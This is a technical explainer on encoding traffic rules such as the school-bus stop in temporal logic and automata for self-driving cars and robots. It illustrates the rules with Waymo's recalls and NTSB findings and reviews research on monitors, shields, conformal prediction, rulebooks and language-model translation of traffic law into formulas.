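# Enforcing temporal safety rules on neural perception and control in self-driving cars and mobile robots

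## Neural driving systems and safety rules that span time

In current self-driving cars and mobile robots, neural networks do much of the work of turning sensor readings into motion. They find objects in camera images, predict where other road users will go and, increasingly, choose the manoeuvre. Many of the rules these machines must obey concern the order of events. For example, a driver who has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus switches its signals off, and no single photograph of the scene shows whether the driver complied. Research on enforcing such temporal rules combines machine learning, which supplies the networks, with formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements in logic and checks systems against them.

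### Waymo's recalls

Public records describe failures to follow the school bus rule in unusual detail. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cause was a feature meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. During a stop, the software could classify its own car as an obstacle to the bus or another priority vehicle and move the car out of the way.

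The feature predated the fault, which began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to treat some school bus stops as cases of impeding. Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September, installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and counted 12 citations and no collisions. According to the filing, the fixed software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over standing still for a bus with active signals.

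*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. In one incident, on 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane while a child prepared to cross to the bus. Human drivers break the same laws an estimated 42 million times a year, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars do better than people around school buses. Testing that claim requires the rate of violations per encounter for both groups, which cannot be calculated from the raw counts alone.

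On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall remedy worked, and opening one is not a finding that the fix failed. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency treats the total count as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents "most" represents.

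*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published in March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later incidents almost step by step. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and has no enforcement powers. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on an undivided Austin street with two through-lanes each way, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. There was no crash.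 The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The freeway recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, that Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide, and that the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. NHTSA's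 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, lists six earlier events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and seven on a single day in May in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which cars drove between the cones. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, but it did not prevent the autumn incidents.

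The hand-signal recall stems from a collision on 8 May 2026. The fullest account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news summary of Waymo's filing. An officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. The junction seemed empty, so the car set off and collided with a vehicle hidden by a large obstruction. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

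The public record does not show how Waymo encodes any of these rules. They might be logical formulas, hand-written conditions, penalties in an optimisation or behaviour that a network learned from driving data. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for the criteria by which the driving system or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus, and for how Waymo detects and classifies such buses. Much of the answer may not become public. In the public copy of Waymo's replies to a separate NHTSA probe, opened after a car struck a child in Santa Monica, no text appears under the question of how the company identifies and maps school zones.

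### A wrong rule, a wrong fact or a wrong action

A self-driving car can pass a stopped school bus because its rule is wrong, because it applied a correct rule to false information, or because it moved even though the rule and the information were both correct. Repairing one of these faults does not repair the others.

The 2025 recall is a case of a wrong rule, though not a clear-cut one. In effect, the cars followed the rule "stay stopped for the bus, unless you are in a priority vehicle's way". The exception did no visible harm until a change in the component that predicts other road users' behaviour began to trigger it. Waymo did not state in the filing whether the cars were actually in anyone's way. This hardly matters, because a car should stay stopped for a stop arm even if it is in the way, and the remedy accordingly changed the ranking.

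On 12 January the rule itself may have been sound. "Stay stopped while a school bus shows active signals" permits a car to go once the statement "this is a school bus with active signals" is false, and the remote worker had just declared it false. A better ranking of priorities would not have prevented this. The prompt also combined two questions (is it a school bus, and are its signals active?), so the "No" does not reveal which one the worker got wrong. The NTSB's account does not include what the car's own cameras had registered. If they had registered the signals correctly, the rule that lets a single human answer override them also needs examination.

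No Waymo incident on the public record clearly belongs to the remaining type, in which the car has the right rule and the right facts but breaks the rule anyway. For example, a network that learned to drive from recordings of people might creep forward when the cars beside it do, and four human drivers had just set that example on that Austin street.

Waymo's freeway filing shows that even the manufacturer can find it hard to tell a wrong rule from a wrong fact. It attributes the construction-zone entries to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so the cause could be a wrong rule, a wrong fact or both. The remedy addressed both, and also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The hand-signal collision is even harder to classify. The rule may have been "stay stopped while an officer is signalling stop"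 when it should have been "stay stopped until an officer signals go". Or the rule may have been right, and the software recorded an officer it could not see as one who was no longer there. An outside observer could not tell these two failures apart.

### From sensor to motion

Most driving systems pass information through a chain of stages. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of how researchers build traffic law into automated driving, organises the field along this chain. Cameras, radar and laser scanners deliver raw measurements many times a second. Perception turns these into a list of objects with positions, speeds and attributes, such as a lit red lamp. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Action selection picks a manoeuvre (stop, yield, change lanes), and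 a motion planner computes the exact path and speed. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the vehicle moves, the scene changes and the sensors measure it again. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and a small early mistake can grow as it repeats. For example, a car that misreads a lamp and rolls three metres forward now sees the bus from a worse angle.

A rule can enter the chain at several points. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes the manoeuvres they forbid, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. Other planners include the rule when they compute the path, as a hard limit or a penalty. Either way, the rule's effect depends on every earlier stage. For example, the August 2025 release didn't change the courtesy feature, but it altered predictions, which changed what the cars did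 at school buses.

End-to-end networks merge some or all of these parts. One large network takes in camera images and outputs a path, or even steering commands, and training adjusts the whole network at once. In robotics, the best-known form is the vision-language-action model, which also accepts a verbal instruction. Merging the parts avoids losing information at hand-designed interfaces between the stages. However, the system may no longer contain a value that a program can read for a fact such as "the bus signals are on". To enforce rules, engineers then have to train the network to report such facts as an extra output, run a separate perception system beside it, or check only the path that comes out. Many designs combine the two approaches, using a jointly trained network that still reports objects and predictions at intermediate stages.

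### Traces, properties and the bus rule as an automaton

Deciding whether a car obeyed a rule requires a record of what happened. A *trace* is the sequence of states or observations that a system produces over time. An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of the trace, such as "the car is moving". The Austin incident is a short example in which one proposition has two versions, one with its true value and one with the value that the remote worker's answer gave it.

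| Step | Event | School bus with active signals ahead: in the world | The same, by the worker's answer | Car moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car approaches | true | no answer yet | yes |
| 2 | Car stops and sends its question | true | no answer yet | no |
| 3 | Worker answers "No" | true | false | no |
| 4 | Car drives past the bus | true | false | yes |

The simplest kind of requirement on a trace is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at every moment, such as "the car is at least one metre from every pedestrian". A program can check an invariant one step at a time, without storing earlier steps. The bus rule cannot be checked this way if the program has access only to the propositions of the current step. A car rolling slowly towards a bus with flashing lights obeys the rule if it is still braking, but violates it at the same speed and spot if it has already stopped and set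 off again.

What the program has to remember fits into a small *automaton*, a finite set of states with transitions between them. In words, the rule says that a car must not pass a stopped school bus with active signals and that, once it has stopped for one, it must stay stopped until the signals are off. Four states are enough:

| State | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No bus with active signals ahead | *Approaching* when one appears and the car is moving; *Holding* when one appears and the car is standing |
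| Approaching | Signals active, car has not yet stopped | *Holding* when the car stops; *Clear* when the signals go off; *Violation* if the car passes the bus |
| Holding | Signals active, car standing | *Clear* when the signals go off; *Violation* if the car moves while they are active |
| Violation | The car has broken the rule | None: the automaton stays here |

The *Approaching* state is needed because a rule that said only "once stopped, stay stopped" would have missed the first event that Waymo listed. In that event, on 22 September 2025, the car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, apparently without ever coming to rest. Most of the work of writing rules goes into details like this. The rule writer must also decide whether a car that stopped thirty metres short breaks the rule by creeping up behind the bus, and whether the rule applies at all. Blad notes that state laws differ on whether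 drivers must stop for a bus on a four-lane road or a road with a median, so "ahead" in the table involves a legal test as well as a geometric one.

On the true values of the Austin trace, the automaton goes from *Approaching* to *Holding*, stays there for a step and ends in *Violation*. On the values from the worker's answer, with "no answer yet" counted as true for caution, it goes from *Approaching* to *Holding* to *Clear*, and stays in *Clear* as the car drives past the bus. The automaton works correctly both times. The hand-signal collision has the same structure, with the officer's command in place of the bus signals. If losing sight of the officer sends the automaton from *Holding* back to *Clear*, a passing truck that blocks the view is enough to cancel the command.

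The bus rule is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later, so the *Violation* state has no exit. Every invariant is a safety property, and the automaton also makes it possible to turn the bus rule into an invariant. Once the description of the world includes the automaton's current state, the rule becomes "the automaton is not in *Violation*", and any tool that can handle invariants can handle it.

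The counterpart of a safety property is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something eventually happens, such as "after the bus has gone, the car eventually drives on". No finite trace can refute it, because the car might still set off at the next step. Engineers usually add a deadline, such as "the car drives on within ten seconds", which makes the requirement a safety property because a violation can be observed once the time has passed. Some requirement of progress is still necessary, because a car that stays parked satisfies every rule about buses. Waymo's courtesy feature was meant to help other vehicles make progress, and the 2025 recall happened because progress took priority over safety. Manas and colleagues describe a formal device for such conflicts, the rulebook, which ranks rules so that a planner breaks the less important one when it cannot satisfy both. A rulebook makes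 the ranking explicit, but someone still has to choose it correctly.

### Checking, monitoring and intervening

Engineers can apply an automaton like this one at different times, and the assurance they get depends on when they apply it. Before deployment, they can check a design against it. In formal verification, they try to prove that no trace of a mathematical model of the system reaches *Violation*. In simulation and road tests, they try many traces and look for one that does. A proof covers every trace of the model, so it gives strong assurance if the model is faithful but very little if the model omits, say, a remote worker who gives wrong answers.

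During operation, a *monitor* can read the trace and report whether the car has satisfied the rule, violated it, or done neither yet. It needs no model of the world, but it evaluates only the trace so far, and it reports *Violation* when the car is already moving past the bus. Waymo found its September event through field monitoring, and the Austin district relies on cameras mounted on its buses. Both produce evidence for later repairs but do not stop a car from passing a bus.

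To prevent the violation, a component has to intervene before the car moves. Such a component, called a shield, checks whether each proposed action could lead to *Violation* and, if so, substitutes a safe one. It must therefore predict what each action will cause and always have a safe alternative available. Standing still is nearly always safe at a school bus, but not on a freeway. A monitor or shield inside the car also relies on the system's own information, so on 12 January one that accepted the remote worker's "No" as true would have let the car go.

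### Markov models and conformal prediction

Because perception is sometimes wrong, many results in this field are stated as probabilities. A *Markov chain* is a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is stopped for a bus. In each second, the bus's signals turn off with probability 0.05, and the car misreads them as off and drives away with probability 0.001. Otherwise nothing changes. The chance that the stop ends in a violation is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, even though the chance of an error in any one second is only 0.1%. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choice, so the current state and the chosen action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The car might hold, creep or ask for help, and an algorithm can search for the policy, the assignment of actions to states,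 that minimizes the probability of reaching *Violation*. Both models assume that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If low sun causes the misreading, an error in one second makes an error in the next far more likely, and the 2% is wrong unless "low sun" is part of the state. The car usually cannot observe the full state, so it has to work with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

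*Conformal prediction* puts an error bound on a network's output without modelling how the network works. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers run it on 99 recorded calibration cases that were not used in training and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, they multiply 0.95 by 99 + 1, rounding up if the result is not a whole number, and take the error at that place in the list, here the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.8 metres, a planner keeps the car out of a circle of radius 0.8 metres around the predicted position. The bound holds because, if the next case and the 99 old ones come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the 95th smallest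 of the old errors. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the required place is past the end of the list, and the method gives no finite bound at 95%. For facts such as "signals on" or "signals off", the same method produces a set of labels that contains the true one with the chosen probability, and a set containing both labels is a reason for the car to remain stopped.

The counting relies on the old cases and the new one being *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Driving data can easily violate this assumption. Ninety-nine consecutive video frames of one bus are closer to one case than to 99. A new software release that changes how the car moves, or how it predicts others, can make old errors a poor guide to new ones, and a fleet that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city encounters cases missing from its calibration set. The 95%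 is also an average over all cases, so the rate could be 99% at noon and 70% at dusk, when school buses are still running in winter.

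## Writing driving and navigation rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic expresses a rule in a line or two of symbols, which existing software converts into an automaton. A rule writer could instead draw an automaton like the one for the bus rule for every paragraph of a traffic code, but this would be slow and the drawings would be hard to check.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then). It adds four operators that refer to the rest of the trace.

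| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step | `brake → X slower`: if the car brakes now, it is slower one step later |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step | `G ¬collision`: the car never collides |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step | `F docked`: the robot reaches its charging dock at some point |
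| p U q ("until") | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that | `folded U inside`: the robot keeps its arm folded until it is through the doorway |

Operators can be nested. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives the example `G (pedestrian_on_road → (slow_down U pedestrian_on_sidewalk))`. Textbook LTL describes infinite traces, but recorded drives end, so many robotics projects use a finite-trace version in which "always" means "until the recording stops" and "next" is false at the last step.

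LTL expresses only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time windows, so `F≤5 p` means that p becomes true within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the windows and replaces the propositions with inequalities over measured quantities. A speed limit, for example, becomes `G (v < v_max)`. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL is the preferred logic for rules of the road.

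STL builds formulas from conditions of the form μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ computes a number from the current signals, and combines them with "not", "and" and a timed "until". *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines φ U[a,b] ψ as true at step k if ψ is true at some step k′ between k+a and k+b, and φ is true at every step from k up to, but not including, k′. The other operators are abbreviations. F[a,b] ψ stands for "true U[a,b] ψ", and G[a,b] φ stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, meaning that φ is true throughout the window.

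### The bus rule as two formulas

Four propositions are enough for the bus rule. Let `bus` mean that a school bus with active signals is a short way ahead, `off` that this bus's signals are off, `stopped` that the car is standing, and `pass` that the car is driving past the bus. An obvious way to require a stop within five seconds is

`G (bus → F≤5 (stopped ∨ off))`

This is wrong. A car that drives past the bus at full speed and halts at a red light four seconds later satisfies it. A timed "until" closes the gap:

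`G (bus → (¬pass U≤5 (stopped ∨ off)))`

Now the car may not pass the bus until the car has stopped or the bus's signals have turned off, and one of these must happen within five seconds. The five-second limit also determines how far "a short way" must be, because a car doing 50 km/h that brakes evenly to a halt in five seconds covers about 35 metres.

For the requirement to stay stopped, the natural first attempt is

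`G ((bus ∧ stopped) → (stopped U off))`

The trouble is that "until" promises that its second part will come true. If the bus breaks down with its lights flashing, or the recording ends while children are still boarding, the formula counts a violation against a car that did everything right. The formula is also no longer a safety property, since no finite part of an endless trace can show that the signals will never go off. In effect it places a duty on the bus. Logicians therefore use "weak until", written W, which drops the promise: `p W q` means `(p U q) ∨ G p`. The corrected rule is

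`G ((bus ∧ stopped) → (stopped W off))`

It allows the signals to stay on forever, provided the car does not move while they are on. This is the *Holding* state of the automaton in the previous section.

### The satisfaction margin

A verdict of true or false does not distinguish a near miss from a wide one. STL has a second reading that returns a number, the satisfaction margin, which papers usually call "robustness". It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

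| Formula | Margin at step k |
|---|---|
| μ(s) ≥ 0 | the value of μ at step k |
| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each step k′ in the window, the smallest value among ψ's margin at k′ and φ's margins before k′; then the largest of these results |

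Suppose a robot passes a person at distances of 5.0, 3.1, 1.6 and 2.4 metres. Subtracting a 2-metre threshold gives 3.0, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.4. The margin of "always at least 2 m away" is the smallest of these, −0.4, so the robot broke the rule by 40 centimetres. The margin of "eventually at least 2 m away" is the largest, 3.0.

For an example of "until", suppose the robot's speeds at the same steps are 1.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 m/s, and the rule is "stay at least 2 m away until you are slower than 0.5 m/s". The margins of the speed condition are −1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the wait ends at the first step, the result is −1.0, at the second −0.5, at the third 0.2 and at the fourth −0.4, because by then the robot has already been too close. The largest of these is 0.2, which is positive, so the robot kept the rule.

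The size of the margin shows how large measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. If every distance in the example is off by less than 0.4 metres, the robot still broke the "always" rule, but an error of half a metre could reverse that verdict.

However, the margin of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. A robot that comes within 1.6 metres of someone for a tenth of a second gets −0.4, and so does one that stays there for an hour. For "eventually", only the best moment counts, and the 3.0 above comes from the first step, before the robot had got anywhere near the person. This dependence on one moment also causes difficulties when engineers train networks on the margin, as a later section explains. The margin can also depend on the scale the engineer chose for each signal. In the "until" example, the calculation compared 0.2 metres per second with distances in metres.

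### From statute to formula

Much of the published work on formalised traffic law concerns Germany. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues draw on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They collect the legal sources for a rule, restate it in precise ordinary language that a lawyer can check, define the predicates it needs, and then write the formula in MTL.

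Take the duty to keep a safe distance. In the ordinary-language version, a car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if that vehicle suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time, three seconds in the experiments, to restore it. With the names shortened, the formula for each other vehicle is

`G ((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O≤3 (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)`

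The operator O means "at least once in the past", and P means "at the previous step". The expression inside O is true when a vehicle is cutting in now but was not doing so one step earlier, which marks the start of a cut-in. The exception is in the "if" part of the formula, so the formula imposes no requirement for three seconds after a cut-in starts.

Each predicate then needs a definition in terms of measurable quantities. A vehicle counts as cutting in if it straddles two lanes, touches the car's own lane and points towards it. The distance is safe if the gap exceeds

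`v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v·t`

where v and v_f are the speeds of the car and of the vehicle in front, b and b_f are their strongest braking, and t is the car's reaction time. This is the car's own stopping distance, including the stretch it covers before it reacts, minus that of the vehicle in front.

The meaning of "safe" now depends on the values chosen for b, b_f and t. Maierhofer and colleagues chose b = 10 m/s², b_f = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 11.1 metres. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and takes one second to react, the required gap is 43.4 metres, nearly four times as long. They also set thresholds for other vague terms. Braking is "abrupt" above 2 m/s², a speed is "slightly higher" if the difference is less than 5.55 m/s, and a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 2.78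 m/s or less.

Suppose a van cuts in six metres ahead at equal speed. The formula allows the car to keep a six-metre gap for three seconds, after which the gap must be more than 11.1 metres. This is looser than the sentence the formula came from, which grants the grace period when the other vehicle has caused the short gap. The formula has no condition on the cause, so the car could accelerate towards the van during those seconds without violating it. A van that drifts back and forth over the lane marking can also restart the three-second period.

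A German project with a carmaker and a law firm, described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), formalised 111 highway rules without committing to a single threshold for each vague term. Each rule has two versions, one that accepts only behaviour that certainly complies and one that flags only behaviour that certainly violates the rule. A person judges the cases in between.

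Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their stop-sign rule requires a car to have stood in front of the line for three seconds at some point before crossing it. German law, as they summarise it, requires drivers to stop and give way, and they set the three-second parameter themselves. For yellow lights, they relied on court rulings and required a car to stop only if it can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². The bus rule above needs a similar clause, because a driver may be ten metres from the bus when its lights come on.

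Researchers can also prove that a monitoring program implements its definitions correctly. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) states traffic rules abstractly in the theorem prover Isabelle, makes each atomic proposition concrete in a verified way, and generates monitoring code from the result. The proof does not establish whether "safe distance" has the right definition, which remains a legal question.

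### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and time to collision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, derives its rules from worst-case physics instead of a statute. For one car following another, it assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time t and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The smallest gap that rules out a collision under these assumptions is

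`d_min = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)`

or zero if the result is negative. With the values used above and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the gap at 30 m/s comes to 16.0 metres, compared with 11.1 in the German formula, because RSS allows for a car that is still speeding up when the one ahead brakes.

RSS also prescribes what to do once the gap is too short. In STL, and leaving aside the limit on acceleration, the duty is roughly

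`G (unsafe → F≤t (brake W (safe ∨ stopped)))`

The car must start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe or it has stopped. Mehdipour and colleagues describe work that writes the RSS assumptions in STL as assume-guarantee conditions, which state what the car guarantees if others stay within their limits. Existing testing and verification tools can then be applied to RSS. However, Maierhofer and colleagues point out that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they were not derived from a national code, so a car could satisfy them and still drive illegally.

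A simpler measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks a two-second minimum on a tree of forecasts with one branch for each choice the car could make. In its main example, the car approaches a fork at 5 m/s. The vehicle ahead on the left branch also travels at 5 m/s, so the gap never closes and the branch is safe. The vehicle ahead on the right branch travels at 2 m/s with 5.5 metres between bumpers, which gives 1.8 seconds and violates the rule. A check took at most 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 vehicles nearby. The verdicts hold only if the forecast does, and it assumes that surrounding vehicles keep their acceleration constant. The rule also permits tailgating, because the gap between two cars travelling at the same speed is not closing. It allows a two-metre gap at 30 m/s, which both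 safe-distance formulas forbid.

### Ranking rules that conflict

If a fallen tree blocks the lane beside a solid line, a car must either cross the line or wait indefinitely. A single formula that joins all the rules with "and" is false in both cases, so it does not help the car choose between them.

A rulebook, the ranking of rules from the previous section, can still pick a path. For each rule, the planner measures how badly each path violates it, and it compares paths on the most important rule first, moving down only to break ties. Mehdipour and colleagues give a typical order: clearance to pedestrians, then staying in lane, then the speed limit. The figures here are invented:

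| Path | Clearance too short by | Over the lane marking by | Above the speed limit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 m | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 m | 3 m/s |

The planner discards A, although A keeps two rules perfectly, because keeping lower-ranked rules cannot make up for getting too close to a pedestrian. It then chooses C over B, accepting 3 m/s of speeding to avoid 20 centimetres of encroachment on a lane marking, a trade few drivers would make. A strict ranking treats any difference on a higher rule as decisive, however small, so engineers have to allow a tolerance or place rules of similar importance on the same level. Manas and colleagues describe a version called TORQ, a total order over equivalence classes, which groups rules into levels and ranks the levels so that any two rules can be compared. The section on continuous motion covers how planners search for the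 least bad path.

### Translating rules with language models

Writing formulas by hand requires people who know both traffic law and temporal logic, so researchers have turned to large language models. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a pre-trained model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic (MTL), on the grounds that training a dedicated translator would require a large set of rule-formula pairs that only logic experts can write.

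Recent results depend heavily on the kind of text:

| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed | NeuroSTAR | 96.4% equivalent to the reference formula |
| Synthetic sentences from eight patterns, ambiguous ones removed | NeuroSTAR | 100% equivalent |
| Sections of Virginia's driving law | NeuroSTAR | 83.9% pass a check on one violating trace |
| English engineering requirements (STL-Bench) | ReasonSTL | 51% match the reference; 53% correct in a human check of 100 |
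| About 200 hand-written requirements, English and Chinese | ReasonSTL | 54% match the reference |

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses four generators (two language models, each at two randomness settings) to write candidate formulas in LTL for finite traces. Software converts the candidates into automata and computes example traces that some candidates accept and others reject. A language model judges whether each trace fits the original text, and the generators use these judgments to revise their formulas. The method relies on the sensible observation that judging one concrete sequence of events is easier than writing a correct formula. On the easy tests, however, it improves only slightly on prompting the same models with five examples, which already reached 93.4% on the robot instructions and 97.4% on the synthetic sentences.

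Older benchmarks were flawed. Saha and colleagues found that 76 of the 100 test items in one set also appeared in its training data. Elsewhere the wording was ambiguous. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B, and a translator exposed to the training data can learn which reading is scored as correct.

Real laws are much harder to translate into temporal logic than robot instructions. The Virginia sections average 273 words, compared with nine for the instructions. The four generators' first formulas were equivalent to one another for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25% of the law sections. No reference formulas exist for these sections, so the researchers took one shortest violating trace per formula and judged whether it broke the law. They found that it did for 89 of the 106 sections.

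A formula can pass this test and still be wrong. For the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle, NeuroSTAR produced, in shortened form,

`G ((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F (aside ∧ (aside W (¬siren ∨ officer))))`

where `siren` means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, `officer` that a police officer is directing traffic, and `aside` that the car is standing at the roadside clear of any junction. The formula handles the exception for officers and uses weak until correctly. But the F, which stands for "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", has no deadline. A car that ignores the ambulance and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula. The traces that violate it are those in which the car never pulls over, and any reader will call those violations, so looking at one of them cannot reveal the fault.

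Saha and colleagues identify missing vocabulary as the main source of error. A language model generated the list of 352 propositions, and where the list had no suitable entry, the translation lost the rule's content. For example, the section on aggressive driving, which covers speeding and following too closely, among other behaviors, became `G ¬aggressive_driving`.

Translating requirements into STL also involves handling numbers and units. In STL-Bench, a set of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements that Ye and colleagues built, 73% of the items need a calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet into 3,048 metres. Their system, ReasonSTL, is a small model that runs locally and calls tools for the arithmetic. It matched the reference formula in 51% of the English cases, compared with 31% for DeepSeek-V4 and 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. When people judged the meaning instead, ReasonSTL scored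 53%, DeepSeek-V4 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 53%, because the large models had often written a correct formula in a different form. The large models' real errors included invented operators, faulty conversions and confused signals. ReasonSTL's errors came mainly from non-standard naming of conditions and from ambiguous events, such as "rises above 50", which can describe the moment of crossing or the state of being above. Stronger models have appeared since, so a translator built today would probably do better, but with a success rate near one half, a person has to check every formula.

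*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) makes some of that checking systematic by using conformal prediction to decide when the system should ask the user for help. This guarantees a chosen rate of correct translations. The guarantee may fail on tasks unlike the calibration examples, but in the experiments, success rates on such tasks remained satisfactory with very little help from the user.

### Rules that are precise and wrong

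Critics can fairly say that formalisation turns an open question of interpretation into a hidden error. In a case that nobody foresaw, a judge can interpret a vague statute sensibly, whereas a formula still returns a definite verdict, which may be absurd. The faulty versions of the bus rule are small examples, and the three seconds in which a car may accelerate towards a van are a published one.

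The usual reply is that people can at least look for a precise error. Maierhofer and colleagues ran their interstate rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long. Only 62.9% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limit and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The low safe-distance figure could mean that German drivers tailgate or that the formula is too strict, and someone has to look at the flagged cases to find out which. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on reversing and on forming an emergency lane, but this is even weaker evidence about the formulas. No vehicle reversed and no situation called for an emergency lane, so the recordings tested those rules only for false alarms.

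About 90% of the vehicles recorded at junctions satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been far lower. The drivers who broke the rule rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. This is a real difference between the law and common practice, and engineers must decide which of the two a driverless car should follow. For situations missing from the recordings, Maierhofer and colleagues built test scenarios by hand, including one in which a car runs a red light.

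Legal review also helps, but lawyers read the ordinary-language version, and the loophole in the cut-in rule arose after that stage. Example traces like those NeuroSTAR computes could let lawyers check the formal version too. The "until" and "weak until" versions of the bus rule differ on a trace in which the car stands behind flashing lights until the recording ends, and a lawyer can judge whether that car broke the law without knowing any logic.

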